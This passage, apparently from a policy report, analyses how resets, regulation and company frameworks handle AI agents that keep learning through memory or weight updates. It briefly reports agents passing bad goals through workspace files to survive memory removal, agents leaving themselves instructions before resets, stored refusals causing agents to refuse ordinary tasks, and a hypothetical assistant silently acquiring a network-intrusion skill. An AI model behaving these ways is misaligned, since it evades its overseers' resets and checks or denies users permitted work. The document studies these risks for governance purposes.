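Regular resets limit how long a bad lesson can last. If an agent stores a bad entry in one session out of a thousand on average, resetting it every hundred sessions keeps its chance of holding a bad entry below about 10%. Without resets, that chance reaches 63% after a thousand sessions. The 10% figure assumes that each reset removes the bad entries.

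Shortening an agent's context isn't a reliable way to reverse changes in its behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied whether long coding sessions changed the manner and identity presented by 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted substantially, and replacing the old session with a summary, known as compaction, didn't reliably reset them. The models continued sessions that other models had produced, so nobody yet knows how much each would drift on its own work.

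Even a full reset can leave lessons behind in files that the agent reads again. When Das, Tay and colleagues took away their agents' memory tool, some agents passed on bad goals through ordinary files. A developer would have to check the workspace as well as the memory. An agent that knew when it would next be reset might also leave itself instructions.

After each reset, an agent has to relearn what was erased. If that takes five days, monthly resets leave it below its best for about a sixth of the time, and resets every ten days for half of it. Some lessons also take longer to learn than the time between resets. For example, a health assistant that is reset monthly can't notice that its user gets depressed every winter. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a method that updated some weights but reset them after each input showed little lasting improvement.

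Forgetting can be dangerous too. An assistant that loses a note about a penicillin allergy may be less safe than one that has drifted a little. The list of facts to keep therefore has to include warnings and past refusals, although stored refusals made agents turn down ordinary tasks in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Each addition to the list also creates another way for a bad lesson to be kept.

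Resets greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the agent resets every month, each simulated history needs to cover only a month. At 50 tasks a day, 3,000 histories then take 4.5 million tasks, compared with 27 million if each history covers six months. The results would also apply to later months, as long as the work stays similar and the list of retained facts stays short.

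## How law and company policy treat systems that keep learning

Most AI rules assume that someone can identify the version of a system they apply to. A regulator approves a particular version, the maker's documents describe that version, and after an accident a court asks who made it and what was wrong with it. Identifying the version is easy when an agent returns to its tested version every month, but harder when it never resets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions, or ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

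Liability also becomes less clear when a model keeps learning. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that trains its model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance seller's use of it then teaches it to discriminate illegally. The seller caused the change, but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have tested for it. The developer knows how to test for it, but no longer controls what the model learns. Today, AI companies are a natural target for regulation because they both know how to test their models and control what the models learn.

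The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, partly address systems that keep learning. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective, and a maker may be liable for a defect that arises after sale if it still controls the product. But the rules compensate people for harm such as injury and damaged property, not for discrimination alone, and they don't specify when a developer should test a system again.

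### Learning within a plan

The EU AI Act addresses systems that keep learning, mainly those it classes as "high-risk", such as systems that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

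*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. Retraining may slightly change the software's performance for different demographic groups. If the provider assessed such shifts in advance and they stay within the limits it set, the retailer can carry on. A larger shift could require a new assessment.

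This gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly. Providers also carry out their own assessments, with no outside body involved, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring. A vague plan could therefore cover a lot of learning unless regulators insist on measurable limits.

Another weakness is that the law may not cover small changes that add up. Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications". The final law refers only to "a change", so a provider could argue that each of 500 small updates is too minor to count. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise companies' costs. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported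 or contributed to the project behind Schnurr's paper.) The check seems worth the cost, because reviewing each update separately would miss a slow decline.

A planned change to one system can also affect others that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk and others to advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. An update that stays within the first system's plan improves its scores for elderly patients. The other systems rely on those scores and may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed them.

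Article 15 requires providers to design learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, hiring software that rarely shortlists older applicants could learn from the resulting hiring records that employers don't want them. The appliedAI Institute's practical guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, treats the requirement as a duty to prevent bias. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied was also in a feedback loop, but the problem was overly generous refunds rather than bias, and customer service isn't normally a high-risk use.

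Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale and correct problems. A recital on the Future of Life Institute's website gives systems that continue to learn as one reason for this duty. Without monitoring, providers cannot know when such a system has learned something they did not plan for.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, also changed Article 43, but its explanation of that change covers assessment procedures and doesn't mention the exception for learning. Systems on the market before the deadlines can generally stay there without meeting these duties until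 their makers significantly change the design. A system that keeps learning could come to behave very differently without such a change.

### General-purpose models and agents with memory

The Act's idea of learning seems broad enough to include memory. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which an agent can do by reading its own notes. The Act defines training data more narrowly, as only the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", such as weights. An agent's notes look more like input data, so the Act's quality requirements for training data probably don't apply to them.

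The larger obstacle is that most always-on agents aren't high-risk systems, because companies sell them for general use. A company that turns one into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The law is less clear when HR staff ask their general assistant to compare candidates. An agent might also start ranking applicants unprompted after months of helping the HR department. Schnurr points out that the Act's rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit this case, because nobody has decided to use the agent for hiring. A general-purpose system also has no original conformity assessment against which to compare its new behaviour.

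Separate rules for the general-purpose models inside these agents have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Wilf-Townsend notes that such thresholds become less reliable if models can gain abilities after training.

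The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these stricter rules. Meta declined to sign it that year. A developer that signs must repeat its full risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One such ground is a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do or which tools it can use. The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

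These triggers come closer than any other EU rule to covering an agent that learns, because they can apply without a new release. But the Code's examples of causes are further training, extra tools and more computing power, not accumulated memory. A developer could argue that a user's notes change only the system around the model. The AI Office would have a good answer, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose and to consider software into which others may foreseeably build the model.

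The six-month rule has large exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed in these respects, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. The first exception is awkward for a learning agent, because the developer has to test the agent to find out whether it has changed.

The rules apply even less often to businesses that retrain someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a business normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a business retrains it on 100 million a day, using the same computing power per token. Even if regulators added up every update, the business would take about 137 years to reach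 the threshold, though it could change the model's behaviour in an afternoon.

### Medical devices and change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned change in more detail. A maker normally has to apply again before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some of these changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

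1. A description of a limited number of specific changes. It should state whether people or software will make them, and whether they will affect every device or only those at a particular site.
2. A protocol for making each change, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

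For instance, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of fractures in images it wasn't trained on. If the new version finds only 94%, the maker can't release it under the plan. Detecting tumours would be a new use, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas many EU providers will assess their own plans. The protocol also commits the maker to testing each change when it happens, not just forecasting its effects. The guidance allows for automatic updates, but makers typically retrain the software, test it and release a locked version, as Cursor does with Composer. There seems to be no documented case of an authorised device that keeps changing its own algorithm while doctors use it on patients.

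Unlike a fracture detector, which has one task and a measurable error rate, a general assistant that learns from each user could change in more ways than anyone could list in advance. The FDA's approach might still work for parts of such an assistant. For example, the assistant could be free to learn a user's preferences but have to pass tests before it learns to use new tools.

### State laws and company frameworks

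California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves much of that phrase's meaning to the companies. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report, and they must review those frameworks at least once a year. New York's governor signed a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

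The AI law that Colorado legislators passed in 2024 contained an exception, much like the EU's, for changes that a system learns after release, provided that the company had planned for them. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 while they debated revisions.

Companies' published frameworks are somewhat broader than SB 53, but they are mostly written as if a model changes only when its developer changes it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for new testing when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or when a significant new feature makes the old report inapplicable. Launching a memory feature could count, but it's unclear from the framework whether accumulating a year of notes in that memory would. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a further assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities", but an agent with the same weights and more notes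 may not count as a later version.

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to counting accumulated changes by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had built up. The rule concerned progress in Anthropic's own methods, but a company could apply the same principle to its customers' agents. Live weight updates would fit all three frameworks better than memory does, because they change the model itself.

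### A dangerous skill without a new release

Suppose a small IT company uses an always-on assistant for six months. Before release, testers found that the model couldn't break into a well-defended network on its own. While repairing customers' servers, the assistant saves notes about what worked and writes dozens of small tools. By the sixth month, it can use these notes and tools to break into such networks. Its weights are unchanged, and the developer has released nothing new.

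The table shows how the rules would probably apply, and what would change if the assistant had learned the skill through live weight updates instead.

| Rule | What prompts a new assessment | Skill learned through notes | Skill learned through weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (not yet in force) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | No, because the assistant isn't high-risk | No, for the same reason |
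| EU Code of Practice | A material change in abilities, tendencies or tools | Probably, once the developer knows | Yes, once the developer knows |
| FDA rules | A significant change outside the plan | No, because it isn't a medical device | No, for the same reason |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Probably not | Depends partly on the developer's criteria |
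| Company frameworks | A new model, major feature or large gain in ability | Unclear | Probably, if the company notices |

The Code gives the best answer, but only if the developer finds out. If the notes are private and the customer's contract bars the developer from keeping data, the developer may have no reason to suspect anything. The six-month report may not help either, because by then the developer has often released a better model and the old one is no longer among its most capable. Anthropic's Fable, for example, went from version 5 to 5.2 in less than six months. If the IT company moves its assistant to the newer model and keeps the notes, the newer model's safety report may still describe the model without the notes.

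The law is stricter once harm occurs. If the assistant causes a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer that follows the Code must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Under SB 53, discovering a dangerous skill isn't in itself an incident that the developer must report.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's full risk process as one for major deployment decisions, such as a new model or a significant update. Companies will mostly use it that way. But nobody made such a decision about the IT company's assistant after the first day.

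### Expiry dates and continuous certification

Regulators could give safety reports an expiry date. This is probably the easiest reform to administer, since the developer does the testing and the regulator only checks the date. However, a dangerous skill could still go unnoticed until the next test, and retesting the model with an empty memory would never catch a case like the IT company's assistant. An expiry rule for agents with memory should therefore require tests on copies of agents already in use.

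The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes limits on how far a system may drift before it needs a new evaluation. Regulators, like developers, would have difficulty finding a good measure of that distance. The initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, which would make approval much simpler because a regulator could certify the fixed part once. However, nobody has shown how to do this reliably in a large language model, and notes can weaken safe behaviour even when all the weights stay fixed.

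Under continuous certification, the most ambitious of these proposals, regulators would monitor a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. This could catch the IT company's assistant in its fifth or sixth month. It would also let a government observe the work of everyone who uses such an assistant, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies raises real privacy concerns. A regulator could reduce them by collecting only aggregate figures, such as the share of sampled agents that fail a test, and asking for details only when that share rises.

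Regulators would also need many more people to review every update. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people to implement the Act overall. They expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies. If each of the 100 staff reviewed one update a day for 220 days a year, the unit could review 22,000 a year. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, produces about 1,750 a year, so 13 such companies would produce more updates than the unit could review, and personal agents would exceed its capacity much sooner.

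The same experts worry that nobody at the AI Office is assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The July 2026 amendments call on the Commission to provide enough staff, but they also add to the office's work by making it solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark fit that description.

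Update logs would be less work for regulators, who could wait until something goes wrong to request them. In Wilf-Townsend's insurance example, a log could show whether the discrimination began with the developer, the software company or the seller. The Code already addresses part of the problem by calling on companies to keep track of the information that would explain an incident, since they may otherwise lose or overwrite it before they learn of the incident. A log of an agent's notes would be more useful than a log of its weight updates, but it would also contain the user's secrets. The customer should therefore normally hold it, under rules that stop anyone from quietly editing it.

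### Regulating more than the model

Goemans, Altman, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that governments should keep rules about models but also need other kinds of rules. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would affect. They point out that an AI system can gain abilities from better software, more computing power or access to restricted data, even if its developer never retrains the model. They discuss continual learning only briefly, but their proposals apply to it too.

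One option is to regulate the whole system, including its memory and tools. This suits the IT company's assistant well, because its new skill came from those parts. But thousands of companies build systems on other companies' models, and few of those systems are dangerous. Goemans and colleagues would focus on systems that can do much more than the model alone.

Another option is to regulate the company, for example by requiring it to have safety staff, internal reporting channels and a procedure for unexpected gains in ability. Wilf-Townsend doubts that this would be enough if important changes happen after release, beyond the developer's control. That objection is strongest for models that people run on their own computers. OpenAI runs its customers' dots on its own cloud computers, so it could still sample, pause or reset them. Goemans and colleagues worry more that such requirements could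 become a formality and protect large companies from new competitors.

Governments could also ask cloud providers to look for unusual patterns of computing use. This might reveal someone running thousands of attacks at once, but an assistant that learns by saving text files would hardly show up. Limiting what each agent may access seems more promising. If the IT company's assistant can reach only the servers of customers who have agreed to give it access, its new skill is less dangerous, even if nobody has noticed that it has the skill.

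Critics could reasonably call all this premature, since agents that update their weights from live use are still rare and a patchwork of new rules would stretch regulators further. Goemans and colleagues reply that if governments wait until rules about models have clearly failed, they will have nothing ready to replace them. Governments probably still have some time to prepare for weight updates. But agents with persistent memory are already on sale, and the Commission could clarify now, in its guidance on the Code, that an agent's accumulated notes and tools can count as a material change.
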